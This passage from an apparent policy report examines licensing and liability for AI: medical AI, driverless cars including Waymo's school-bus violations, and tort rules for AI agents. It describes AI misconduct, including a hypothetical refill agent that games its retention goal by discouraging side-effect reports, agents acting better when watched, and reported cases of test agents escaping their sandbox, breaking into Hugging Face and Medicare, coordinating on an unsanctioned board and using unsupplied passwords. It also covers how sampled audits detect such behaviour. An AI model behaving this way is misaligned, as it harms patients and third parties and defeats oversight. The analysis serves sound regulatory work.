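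Investigators also need to know which version of an AI system treated a patient. The Cicero bill requires companies to keep a copy of every version for two years so that the state can replay a decision, but it exempts components the companies can't access, "such as general purpose large language models". If a company builds on another firm's model, the exemption covers the part most likely to have caused an error. The state could close this gap by requiring the model's developer to preserve old versions as a condition of supplying licensed companies.

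Revoking a license works better for AI than for people in one respect. When a model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can stop every copy it hosts within minutes and correct them all at once, whereas a medical board that revokes a license stops only one doctor. But the original mistake is also worse with AI, because every copy shares it.

Revoking an AI system's licence might not stop every copy. A Utah order doesn't apply in Texas. Another company may sell an app built on the same model under a different name and licence. And if the developer published the weights, copies on other people's computers will keep running. The public database in the JAMA proposal would help with apps that share a model, but only if it lists the underlying model as well as the product.

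If 50,000 patients rely on the system for their heart drugs, switching off every copy would mean they all need a doctor in the same week, in a state that adopted AI because it had too few doctors. The Cicero bill requires companies to plan for this and hand over patient records within 72 hours, but the patients would still need someone to see them.

### Discipline without a career

Professional discipline protects future patients and deters misconduct. Protection carries over easily to AI, since a board can order a patch or remove a permission, but deterrence doesn't, because a model has no livelihood or reputation to lose. A reprimand won't change the model's behavior unless the developer uses it in training.

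Deterrence therefore has to work on the company, and its strength depends on how much the licence is worth. At $4.99 a month, 10,000 patients bring in about $600,000 a year. A large developer could easily absorb that loss, even if its system had caused injuries valued at several times as much. A startup whose only product is the licensed system would probably close, which gives it equally strong reasons to be careful and to hide an incident. Fines in proportion to the harm and penalties for late reporting would partly correct the incentives of both companies.

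A licensing law could also hold one person responsible. The Cicero bill requires a medical director, a licensed doctor who oversees the system's safety rules, but provides that the title alone doesn't make the doctor liable for what the system does. That is fair to a doctor who can't inspect each decision, but it leaves the company as the only party with much to lose.

### A refill agent that hides side effects

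Suppose a company tells its refill agent to increase the share of patients who stay on their medication. Patients who mention side effects go to a doctor, and some of them then stop taking the drug. The agent learns that fewer patients mention side effects when it asks, "You're not having any problems, are you?" More patients then stay on their medication, including some whose drug is making them ill.

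The agent would pass any exam on drugs and side effects, and supervision might miss the problem too. A doctor who reads the agent's summary sees a patient with no side effects and approves the renewal, so the doctor and the agent agree almost every time. The doctors in Utah judged whether a renewal was appropriate from information the AI had gathered, which is the information this agent would distort.

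One reply is logging. If doctors read the conversations and not only the summaries, someone may notice the odd question. Another is to check with the patient. Say the agent hides a side effect in 1% of cases, and nurses phone 100 of its patients, chosen at random. The chance that they reach at least one affected patient is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

If an AI agent hides side effects in one case in 1,000, a reviewer who checks 100 cases has about a 10% chance of seeing it happen. Checking 1,000 cases raises the chance to about 63%. Licensing can therefore catch frequent misbehavior if reviewers collect their own evidence, but it is much less likely to catch rare misbehavior, especially in an agent that behaves better when it can tell that someone is checking.

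Complaints would add little here, because the patients don't know what the agent should have asked. Complaints work better when the victim notices the harm, and anyone should be able to complain to a licensing board, including third parties without a contract with the company.

A licence could also help outsiders by making violations easier to establish. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was answering a question about medical spending. If it had needed a licence that allowed it to use only published data, the break-in would have violated the licence even if nobody found a defect in the model or a lapse in OpenAI's testing. But answering questions is not a profession, and no board could write a separate scope of practice for every task a general-purpose agent is given. The board would also depend on the company to report the break-in, because Services Australia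 had not noticed it and so could not complain.

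## Driverless cars: product, component and driver at once

A driverless taxi is a product, and its software is a component, usually in a car made by another company. The software also does the driving, which people need a licence to do. Regulators in the United States and Britain have had to work with all three descriptions at once.

### Google's letter and what followed

In November 2015 Google asked the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) how federal standards applied to a car without a steering wheel or pedals. Federal rules defined the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering controls, so nobody in Google's car would meet the definition.

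NHTSA (2016) agreed to treat the self-driving system as the driver. The agency reasoned that if no occupant can drive, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". It also called the system "an item of motor vehicle equipment", so it treated the same software as both a driver and a part.

Treating the software as the driver did not solve all of Google's problems with the safety standards. The brake standard required a foot control, and NHTSA said it could not remove that requirement by interpretation, even though the software has no feet. Another standard required warning lights that the driver could see. The software could count as the driver there too, but NHTSA had no test for whether software "sees" a light, so it could not check that the car complied. NHTSA invited Google to apply for exemptions and said it would consider updating its definition of a driver.

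In 2023, the engineer Philip Koopman told Congress that federal vehicle standards still did not cover how safely a computer drives (*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*). NHTSA could investigate defects and seek recalls, but usually only after something had gone wrong. Part of the difficulty is that the federal government regulates automotive equipment, while the states regulate drivers, licensing and registration (Widen and Koopman, 2023, *Winning the Imitation Game*). When the driver is a piece of equipment, it is unclear which government should regulate it. One state, Florida, has responded with a rule that the automated system is the operator.

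### How Britain divides the job

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* mostly avoids the question of what the software is. It builds on the existing checks on vehicles and gives each of the other jobs to somebody:

| Stage or role | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Type approval | The vehicle meets technical safety and environmental standards, like any other car |
| Authorisation | The government decides that a self-driving feature can drive safely and legally in specified places and conditions |
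| Authorised self-driving entity | A company keeps the vehicle up to that standard and answers for how it drives |
| Licensed operator | A company detects and deals with problems on journeys where nobody in the car is in charge |
| User-in-charge | A person in the car could take control but is not driving |

The "operator" in this law is a company, and therefore a deployer in the terms used here.

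Type approval treats the car as a product, while authorisation is closer to a driving test. A feature might pass for motorways in dry weather and fail for city streets. Both companies must be reputable, financially sound and competent, requirements similar to those for a professional licence.

The Act also judges software by the rules for human drivers. A vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence, or would bring a penalty charge, if a person were in control. For this purpose, the law assumes that nothing can be proved about that imaginary person's state of mind. Speeding is an offence whatever the driver was thinking, so a speeding car commits an infraction without anyone having to establish what the software intended.

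After an infraction, the government can order the self-driving entity to change its software, fine it, or make it compensate road users for their losses. The government can also suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. Giving the government false safety information, or withholding information that it requires, is punishable by up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a certain kind of incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. A senior manager who consents to the original offence is also guilty of it.

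The user-in-charge has immunity from prosecution for how the car drives itself. If the car asks the user to take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed for doing so runs out, although the car must still deal safely with a user who fails to respond. The user is still legally a driver in other respects, so a drunk user could face charges. A passenger in the back of a driverless taxi cannot take control, and the Act does not treat that passenger as a driver.

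Compensation mostly runs through an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. According to *Governing autonomous vehicles* (2018), the point of keeping these accidents within motor insurance is faster compensation. It also notes that British product law protects a manufacturer if only later scientific advances revealed the defect. An insurer that pays a cyclist £30,000 might therefore be unable to recover it, but the cyclist would keep the money without having to argue about the software.

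### The June 2026 safety principles

The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the 2024 Act until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. In June 2026 the Department for Transport published a draft for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026), leaving the details of the authorisation process for a later consultation. Britain then had trials and small pilots but no self-driving vehicles at scale. A United Nations regulation on automated driving, which would feed into type approval, should come into force in early 2027 if countries adopt it.

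The draft sets the minimum standard as a "careful and competent" human driver. This is higher than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Ten principles describe the expected behavior, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, taking care around vulnerable road users and staying within the limits of the vehicle's design.

Some people think this standard is too low. *Ten Times Safer*, from the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, notes that human driving produced more than 40,000 deaths in 2023. It proposes that the software be ten times safer than people overall and no worse than them in any set of conditions. The department replies that nobody has a measurable definition of a higher standard, and that demanding one would delay cars that are already safer than average. That argument is reasonable for the first few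 years but gets weaker as the technology improves, and the Act lets the government revise the principles.

The department also decided against a numerical target, because early fleets will be too small to test one. The arithmetic supports it. Britain has about one road death per 192 million miles, a figure that Koopman and Widen cite. By the method used for the reactor's controller, a fleet would need about

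$$3 \times 192 \text{ million} = 576 \text{ million}$$

miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. The published safety research on Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers, which is strong evidence about injuries but says much less about deaths.

### A police notice without a driver

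Since July 1, 2026, a California police officer who sees an apparent traffic violation by a driverless car can issue a notice to the company that makes the technology, according to the state DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The officer can tell the car's remote operator about the notice and leave it with the car's registration papers.

The company must send the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours. If the officer reasonably believed that the driving endangered somebody and marked the notice for priority review, the deadline is 24 hours. A company that misses a deadline risks having its permit to test or run driverless cars restricted, suspended or revoked.

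The notice records an alleged violation, mainly to inform the regulator that controls the permit. The company must deliver the complaint against itself, but it has reason to comply because the penalty for not doing so is severe and the officer knows that the notice exists. The greater weakness is that an officer must first learn of the violation.

### The computer driver

Notices and permits do not compensate crash victims. Philip Koopman, of Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, want legislatures to create a legal category called the "computer driver", which they describe in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* as a legal fiction. The software would not own anything or go to court. A jury would decide whether it drove with the care expected of an attentive, unimpaired human in similar circumstances. If not, the manufacturer would be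 liable for negligence.

Suppose a robotaxi runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's wrist, costing her $20,000. The experts she would need to prove a software defect could easily cost more than she could win. Under the computer-driver rule, a video of the red light would probably be enough, because a driver who breaks a traffic law without an excuse is usually considered negligent automatically. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, would keep product liability for its more usual role rather than make it the only remedy for everyday crashes.

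The proposal also covers cars that share the driving with a person. The manufacturer would have to monitor whether the person was paying attention, and the person would have to step in when a reasonable driver would know to do so. These duties are meant to stop companies from blaming people for crashes that the technology started.

Koopman and Widen argue that a manufacturer shouldn't escape liability for an occasional mistake because its cars crash less often than people do, since courts don't excuse people in this way. Someone who saves 1,000 lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They also point out that averages can hide an unacceptable pattern, for example if automated cars halved road deaths but every remaining victim was a child getting on or off a school bus.

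Judging a driverless car against a human driver causes two problems. The first is deciding what kind of human driver to use. In January 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo compares its software with a hypothetical driver who is always alert and watching the road, which makes reaction time important. Koopman, according to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, asks whether the car was cautious enough for a chaotic school drop-off. His test is better, because a careful person might have been driving more slowly to begin with. The second problem arises when no human could have avoided a crash but software with better sensors should have. The computer driver would not be negligent, and the victim would need a product liability claim after all. In Britain, the insurer would pay in both cases if the car caused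 the accident.

### A taxi that passes a school bus

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and stay stopped. In late September 2025, some Waymo cars began stopping and then driving on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that an update had changed how its software predicted other vehicles' behavior. The software, which had features to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses, then sometimes treated the stopped car as blocking the bus and drove on.

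Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17 and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. But the incidents continued. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed it too. The NTSB investigates accidents separately from NHTSA.

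Austin's school district had documented 19 violations before the recall, including one while a student was crossing the street, and reported another on January 14. Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the software fix.

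**As a product**, the software had a defect, and Waymo recalled it. Eight weeks after the first known incident, every affected car had new software, and Waymo did not need to write to customers because it owned all the cars. But a recall deals with a particular fault. This one corrected the rule about holding up buses, while the January incident also involved a wrong answer from a person, which is hard to call a software defect.

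The software can be seen as a **component** because Waymo formally recalled it, not the Jaguar cars that carried it. Jaguar's position resembles that of Komatsu, whose press was sound but ended up in somebody else's badly arranged production line. A safety engineer would look at how the parts worked together. The car had already stopped, which was the safe state, and the remote assistant released it. One possible redesign would let the assistant make a car more cautious, but never less, while the car's own sensors detected a stop arm. The drawback is that some cars would get stuck behind broken signals.

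Engineers might also have missed the problem. Waymo told NHTSA that the sensors for avoiding people and collisions kept working while its cars passed the buses, so an analysis that counts only crashes would find little wrong. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticize industry safety standards for concentrating on specifically identified hazards and for keeping assumptions from vehicles that people supervise. Standards for AI in vehicles, such as ISO/PAS 8800, would help if a camera could not recognize a stop arm, but here the car may have recognized it.

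**As a driver**, the car broke the law, whatever the reason. A person who explained that she was trying not to hold up the bus would still get a ticket, even if five other cars had done the same. The evidence is simple too, because the bus had cameras that record passing vehicles. If a car had hit a child, the computer-driver rule would have given the family a strong claim without any inquiry into the update or the assistant.

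| | Product | Component | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Was there a safety defect in the software? | Which part failed, and did the checks around it work? | Did the car pass a bus with its stop arm out? |
| Main evidence | Waymo's engineering analysis | Logs from the car and the remote assistant | Video from the bus |
| Likely response | Recall and a software update for the whole fleet | A different link between car and assistant | A citation, or limits on where and when the cars may drive |

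Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were traveling to and from school. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, mentioned the request in an email asking the company whether it would agree. A licensing authority might impose such a limit on a human driver, and the limit would protect children while engineers worked on a permanent fix.

Neither the driver rules nor the product rules would have been enough alone. A dozen citations would not have fixed the 3,067 cars, and they cost a company like Waymo almost nothing. But a regulator relying only on the recall would have believed that the problem ended in November 2025, while the school districts' records of individual violations showed that it continued.

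The original fault also comes close to goal-directed misbehavior. Nothing had broken, and the cars violated the law to achieve something Waymo had built them to achieve. If the only problem was that the software wrongly concluded the car was blocking the bus, this was a plain error. But Waymo's fix also stopped the software from ranking the free movement of other vehicles above staying put for a school bus, which suggests that its priorities were wrong too. Under the driver rule, a court or regulator can act without settling which it was.

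### What carries over to other AI agents

Cars are an unusually easy case because they have one task and one road code, and the people they can injure are on or near the road. An AI agent may draft a contract and reorganize a company's files on the same day, and it can harm someone on another continent.

Britain requires one named company to be responsible for each authorised vehicle at all times, and the government must keep a public register of these companies. The requirement would carry over well to AI agents because it doesn't depend on the task. Hugging Face, by contrast, could not name who was responsible when it first disclosed its breach. Agents would need some equivalent of a number plate, such as an identifier attached to their requests to other computers. A capable agent might remove its identifier, so websites would have to refuse requests without one.

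Britain's rules also apply to using a vehicle on the road, not to selling it. With some exceptions, it is an offence to use a vehicle that nobody is in a position to control unless an authorised feature is driving and a licensed operator oversees the journey. This applies to prototypes too. A similar rule for agents with open internet access would have covered OpenAI's models during the Hugging Face test, whereas product liability probably does not.

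The clause about the imaginary driver's state of mind would be harder to copy for AI agents. It works on the road because many traffic offences do not depend on what the driver was thinking, but hacking offences usually do. If a legislature applied the same assumption to an agent that broke into a database, there would often be no offence, because nobody could prove that the imaginary hacker knew the access was unauthorized. Lawmakers would first have to write the equivalent of a road code for agents, with rules about conduct alone. "Do not use a password that the user did not supply" would be a good start, and it would cover the thermostat and the camera price guide.

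In cases like these, comparing an agent with a competent human works better than one might expect. It is hard to say what a competent person would do in every job an agent might get, but a competent bookkeeper does not break into a neighbor's server, and a researcher should not break into Medicare. The comparison is harder when an agent does something no person could do, such as checking a million accounts overnight, because there is no ordinary practice to compare it with.

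Detection may be the biggest difference between driverless cars and AI agents. A car that passes a school bus does so in front of the driver, the children and several cameras. Services Australia did not know for almost three months that an agent had been in its systems. California's 72-hour deadline runs from when the company receives a police notice, so the same rule for agents would not cover a break-in that nobody had noticed. The deadline would have to run from when the incident appeared in the developer's own records, and the developer would need a duty to read them.

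Insurance would also need to change. Motor insurers know roughly how many cars there are and how often they crash, and one crash rarely hurts more than a few people. Koopman and Widen warn that even with cars, a bad software update could cause many severe crashes at once. The problem is worse with AI agents, because copies of one model could damage thousands of companies in an afternoon. Insurers would probably insist on a cap on payouts, which would leave the victims of the largest incidents with the least protection.

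The closest match to a robotaxi is an AI agent with a narrow job, such as one that only files tax returns. A regulator could authorise it for particular forms and accounts, as Britain will authorise cars for particular roads and conditions, and could test it against what a careful accountant would do. For a general-purpose agent, the regulator would have to authorise its tools and permissions instead.

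## Making a company answer for the AI it builds or runs

Britain's rules for self-driving cars require a company to be named as responsible for each vehicle before it goes on the road. The law usually has no such requirement for an AI agent that writes code or answers questions. Even if a court treats the agent as the operator, the agent has no money to pay a victim and can't be imprisoned, so the victim needs a legal basis for making someone else pay.

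### The intent gap

If a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test answers, Hugging Face could have sued under the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, and it lets victims recover the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems. Those costs are most of what Hugging Face is known to have lost, and product liability tends to leave them out. But the Act requires intent, and nobody seems to have intended this break-in.

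Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that legal experts think intent is hard to attribute to an agent acting on its own. One of them, the law professor Gabriel Weil, fears that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

Weil's warning holds only when several other claims fail too. A victim who can't prove intent can still sue for negligence, and OpenAI would have some trouble defending itself because it had seen signs that its models were escaping their test environments. The gap is clearest when a company is more careful. Suppose a developer tests its agent thoroughly and adds every safeguard worth its cost, but one session in five million still ends in a break-in. Nobody intended it, nobody was careless, and there may be no defect, so the victim bears the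 loss. In Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, a lawyer at the firm Carter Ledyard asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

The gap widens when agents hire people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers a case where a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent pursues it by paying unwitting people to carry out a crime. If the landlord's heating agent had hired a handyman to close a valve in the neighbor's cellar, telling him that the cellar belonged to the landlord, the handyman would lack criminal intent. A prosecutor would normally pursue whoever sent an innocent helper, but here a program sent him. Krook points to RentAHuman, a website where agents can already hire people for errands such as taking a photograph or attending a meeting.

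Courts could perhaps close the gap themselves. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds, so legal intent has never simply described someone's state of mind. Courts could likewise attribute an AI agent's conduct to its principals, the people or companies it acts for.

Holding a company responsible for the AI it builds or runs is plausible for contracts and compensation claims but harder for crimes. According to Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, American law holds a corporation responsible for what its employees do within their jobs and for its benefit, while English law requires a senior manager to have acted within their authority. Both require a human with a guilty mind. In the Hugging Face breach, no one had a guilty mind that a court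 could attribute to the company.

### The employer rule

Under the most familiar form of vicarious liability, an employer pays when an employee wrongs somebody in the course of the job, even if the employer chose and supervised that employee carefully. The victim has to show that the wrongdoer was an employee, that the employee committed a legal wrong, and that the wrong fell within the scope of the job.

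Courts interpret "scope of employment" broadly. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus, despite his employer's written instructions not to race or obstruct other buses. The court held the company liable because he was doing his job, however badly, and trying to win business for his employer.

The bus driver's conduct closely resembles goal-directed misbehavior. He pursued his employer's objective by a means his employer had forbidden. By the same reasoning, the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was acting within its job, because it was trying to answer the question OpenAI had given it. An employer is usually not liable when an employee abandons the job for his own purposes, which judges call a "frolic". The nearest equivalent is an agent that takes its objective from text an outsider planted, and the company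 that deployed it could argue that the agent had stopped working for the company.

Hugging Face would gain a lot from this rule, because OpenAI could not defend itself by proving that it had been careful, and Hugging Face would not have to work out which copy of a model did what. METR found that roughly 700 agents carried out the attack and that more than 1,200 had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

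The main objection is that the rule needs a wrongdoer. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that agency law, which covers one person acting for another, disciplines human agents by making them liable. If a client allows an agent to spend $100 on an overnight delivery and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the $50 difference. Human agents also agree to the relationship and can go to prison for a crime, and none of this applies to software.

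This objection is weak as an argument about deterrence. A victim rarely collects much from a bus driver, and employer liability works mainly because it puts the cost on the company, which profits from the driving and can change how its drivers work. The objection is stronger as a matter of logic. An employer is liable for a wrong that someone else commits, and if software owes no legal duties, it can't commit a wrong for the employer to be liable for.

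Courts could avoid this problem by asking whether the act would have been wrong if a human employee had done it, much as the "computer driver" proposal does for cars. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this the "fictive approach" and argues that it will become strained as agents do things no human can do, such as erasing their own memories. The comparison is easy for an agent that uses a stolen password, but it is much harder to decide whether an agent that erased its own memory destroyed evidence or did routine cleanup.

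Courts would also have to decide who the employer is. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, but the frozen house involved a developer, a builder and a landlord. A British case from the 1940s, *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith*, offers some guidance. A harbor authority hired out a crane and its driver to a firm loading a ship, and the driver injured a man. The firm told the driver what to lift, but the harbor authority remained liable because it kept control over how he worked the crane.

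The landlord similarly told the heating agent what to achieve, while the builder and the developer determined how it behaved. That suggests making the builder, the developer or both liable for the stolen password. But if the builder is a small firm, it might have much less money than the developer, and the landlord got the lower heating bill.

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that tort law needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul, because AI mostly resembles traditional products. One refinement would classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, so victims would not have to propose a better design. That would help the woman who lost her family photos to the camera agent, but it would do little for Hugging Face, because the models that attacked it were not yet on sale.

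### The keeper of a dangerous animal

Animals also pursue goals without having any legal intent, and the law has long made their keepers pay. England's Animals Act 1971 defines a keeper as someone who owns an animal or has it in their possession, and it has two main rules:

- *Dangerous species.* These are species that people do not commonly domesticate in the British Islands and whose adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or whose damage is likely to be severe. The keeper of a tiger is liable for any damage it does, however careful the keeper was.
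- *Other species.* The keeper is liable if the damage was likely, or likely to be severe, because of a characteristic that is unusual in the species or appears only at particular times or in particular circumstances. The keeper must have known about the characteristic.

In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), several horses were frightened at night and escaped from their field onto a main road, where one collided with a car and badly injured the driver. The owners had not been careless about the fence, but they were still liable because they knew that horses bolt when they panic.

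The second rule suits AI agents well. OpenAI's own report showed that its agents behaved worst on tasks that might be impossible, so the developer knows about a characteristic that appears in particular circumstances. Under an equivalent rule for AI, OpenAI would probably have to pay Hugging Face, but the landlord, who had never heard of the problem, probably wouldn't have to pay.

Some people would go further. According to Tech Policy Press, Weil has put frontier AI development in the same class as keeping wild animals, which would make developers liable regardless of their care or knowledge. A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, instead compares AI to farm animals, whose owners pay when the animals cause damage. It would make whoever deploys a model liable, even if the model was open source. Victims of an open-weight model would then always have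 someone to sue, but often that person would have no money, like the hobbyist in the earlier example.

An important limit of the tiger comparison is that nobody designs a tiger, so the law never had to divide liability between its maker and its keeper. An AI model's behavior comes mostly from its developer, which can also retrain it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer is arguably the keeper too, but once it publishes the weights, the keeper is whoever downloads them.

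It would also be difficult to list dangerous AI models the way one can list dangerous species. Tigers are as dangerous now as they were fifty years ago, but each new version of a model may behave differently, and a model that is harmless when it can only chat may be dangerous once somebody gives it tools.

### Unusually dangerous activities

Strict liability applies to blasting and to other abnormally dangerous activities. The Restatement (Third) defines an activity as abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

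Weil has argued that building and deploying the most advanced AI models meets this test. A developer would answer that AI is already common, since more than a billion people use it. But using a chatbot is a different activity from training a frontier model, which only a handful of companies do.

The other condition, a highly significant risk of physical harm, is harder to meet. Known incidents have mostly caused clean-up costs, so a judge would have to rely on forecasts to find such a risk. Legislators are better placed than judges to act on forecasts.

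A model bill described in Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The bill counts any of the following as a catastrophe, whether it comes from one event or accumulates over 12 months:

- at least 100 deaths
- at least 500 serious injuries
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

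It would cover only general-purpose models that took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train and are powerful enough to cause such harm. Victims would not have to prove a defect. Deployers and users would be exempt, and any contract requiring them to cover the developer's losses would be void. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions.

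This bill would not help Hugging Face, whose losses were far below the threshold. If the average break-in caused $200,000 of property damage, a developer's agents would have to commit 5,000 of them within 12 months to reach $1 billion. The threshold is also arbitrary, because the families of 100 people killed in an accident could recover without proving a defect, while the families of 99 could not. The institute responds that smaller harms stay under the existing rules, which the bill leaves in place.

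Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act comes closer to covering an ordinary break-in. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Hugging Face, however, would benefit only if clean-up costs counted as harm.

Strict liability can also discourage useful work. Herbosch lists "benefit externalization" among the distinct problems of AI, meaning that much of the benefit goes to people who never pay the developer. If an agent helps a hospital catch infections early, for example, the patients' families and employers gain too. A developer that pays for all the harm its system causes but collects only part of the benefit might withdraw a system that does more good than harm. This is a reason to limit strict liability to risks that a developer can reduce, which surely include the risk that its system breaks into strangers' computers.

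### Harm too large to pay for

A company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil calls such harms "practically non-compensable". They include human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, and an accident that kills a million people, because no insurance policy would cover the damages.

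Suppose a developer's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, and the developer could pay at most $1 trillion. The expected harm per year is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \$10 \text{ trillion} = \$10 \text{ billion},$$

but the developer expects to pay only

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \$1 \text{ trillion} = \$1 \text{ billion}.$$

Strict liability would give a company a reason to spend up to about $1 billion a year on prevention, even though spending $10 billion could be worthwhile.

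Weil proposes awarding punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, in smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. If the developer's models caused one such accident a year, a court would have to add about $9 billion in punitive damages each time. The theory is sound, but American courts could hardly apply it in full. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a break-in that caused $200,000 in losses would normally support less than $2 million.

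Nobody knows the probabilities well enough to do the calculation either. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil agrees that existing tort law does too little to deter very large harms, but he still thinks liability suits AI because its harms are easier to trace to particular systems and companies.

### Ruling out the excuse that the AI did it

Several lawmakers have tried to stop companies from blaming the AI for harm, without creating a new kind of liability. California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm.

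The law would stop OpenAI from arguing that it is not responsible because the model did it, but it does not create a claim, so Hugging Face would still have to prove negligence or some other wrong. OpenAI could still argue that it could not have foreseen the theft, or that somebody else was partly at fault. A good lawyer will recast the barred defense as an argument about foreseeability. The law does help Hugging Face on intervening cause, because OpenAI could not claim that the models' own decision to steal the answers broke the causal chain between its conduct and the breach.

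The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, similarly says that AI agents are not independent actors. If so, a company breaks consumer law when its agent deceives customers, just as it would by deceiving them itself. This helps customers more than it helps outsiders like Hugging Face.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make both developers and "operators" of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The bill's "operators" are the companies and people running the agents, whom this report calls deployers. Stanciuc describes a developer's duty under the bill as putting reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills.

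That duty is close to negligence, so it would be easier to hold OpenAI responsible under it than a careful company. OpenAI had turned off its filters for the test and relied on a test environment that failed to contain the models. It would argue that it needed the filters off to measure what the models could do. A regulator might accept that as a reason to turn off the filters, but not as a reason to leave the models a way onto the internet.

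The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, addresses this gap more directly. The newsletter Transformer reported in December 2026 that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a kind of harm that hacking law does not cover.

The rules would treat two of the earlier cases quite differently. For simplicity, the table assumes that both happened in the United States.

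| Rule | Hugging Face against OpenAI | The neighbor whose pipes froze |
|---|---|---|
| Existing hacking law | Probably fails, because no person intended the break-in | Probably fails, unless the landlord knew about the password |
| Employer rule, extended to AI | Strong, since OpenAI assigned the task and ran the models | Strong, but the builder and the developer would dispute who was the employer |
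| Keeper rule, extended to AI | Strong on fault, weaker on clean-up costs | Strong against a developer that hosts the model and knew of the tendency |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Doubtful without physical harm | Possible, since burst pipes are physical damage, but only against the developer |
| Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophes | No claim, because the loss is too small | No claim, because the loss is too small |
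| Hawley-Murphy bill | Strong, because OpenAI's limits failed | Depends on whether using a password from an old email counts as hacking |

No existing law gives either victim an easy claim. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) concluded that important gaps remain in the law, especially for model developers.

### Europe's withdrawn directive

Several years earlier, in November 2019, a group of experts appointed by the European Commission addressed the same problem in a report on liability for AI and other new technologies. The group proposed that someone who uses an autonomous system in place of a human helper should be liable for the system just as they would be for the helper. It also suggested that courts compare the system's performance with a human's at first, and with that of other available technology once machines outperform people.

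The experts wanted strict liability for technologies that could cause significant harm in public places. It would fall on whoever benefits from the technology and controls its risk. They recognized that two parties could fit this description, one using the system and the other running it in the background with updates and support. On that view, a developer that hosts its own model would often share responsibility with the deployer.

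In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission for a similar law. Those running high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for certain other losses, and would have to carry insurance. They could not avoid liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously, a defense California ruled out five years later. For other AI systems, liability would depend on fault, but the person running the system would have to prove that they had been careful.

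The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, was milder. It kept liability based on fault and tried to make fault easier to prove. A court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the victim proved that the company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could presume that the breach had led to the AI's harmful output.

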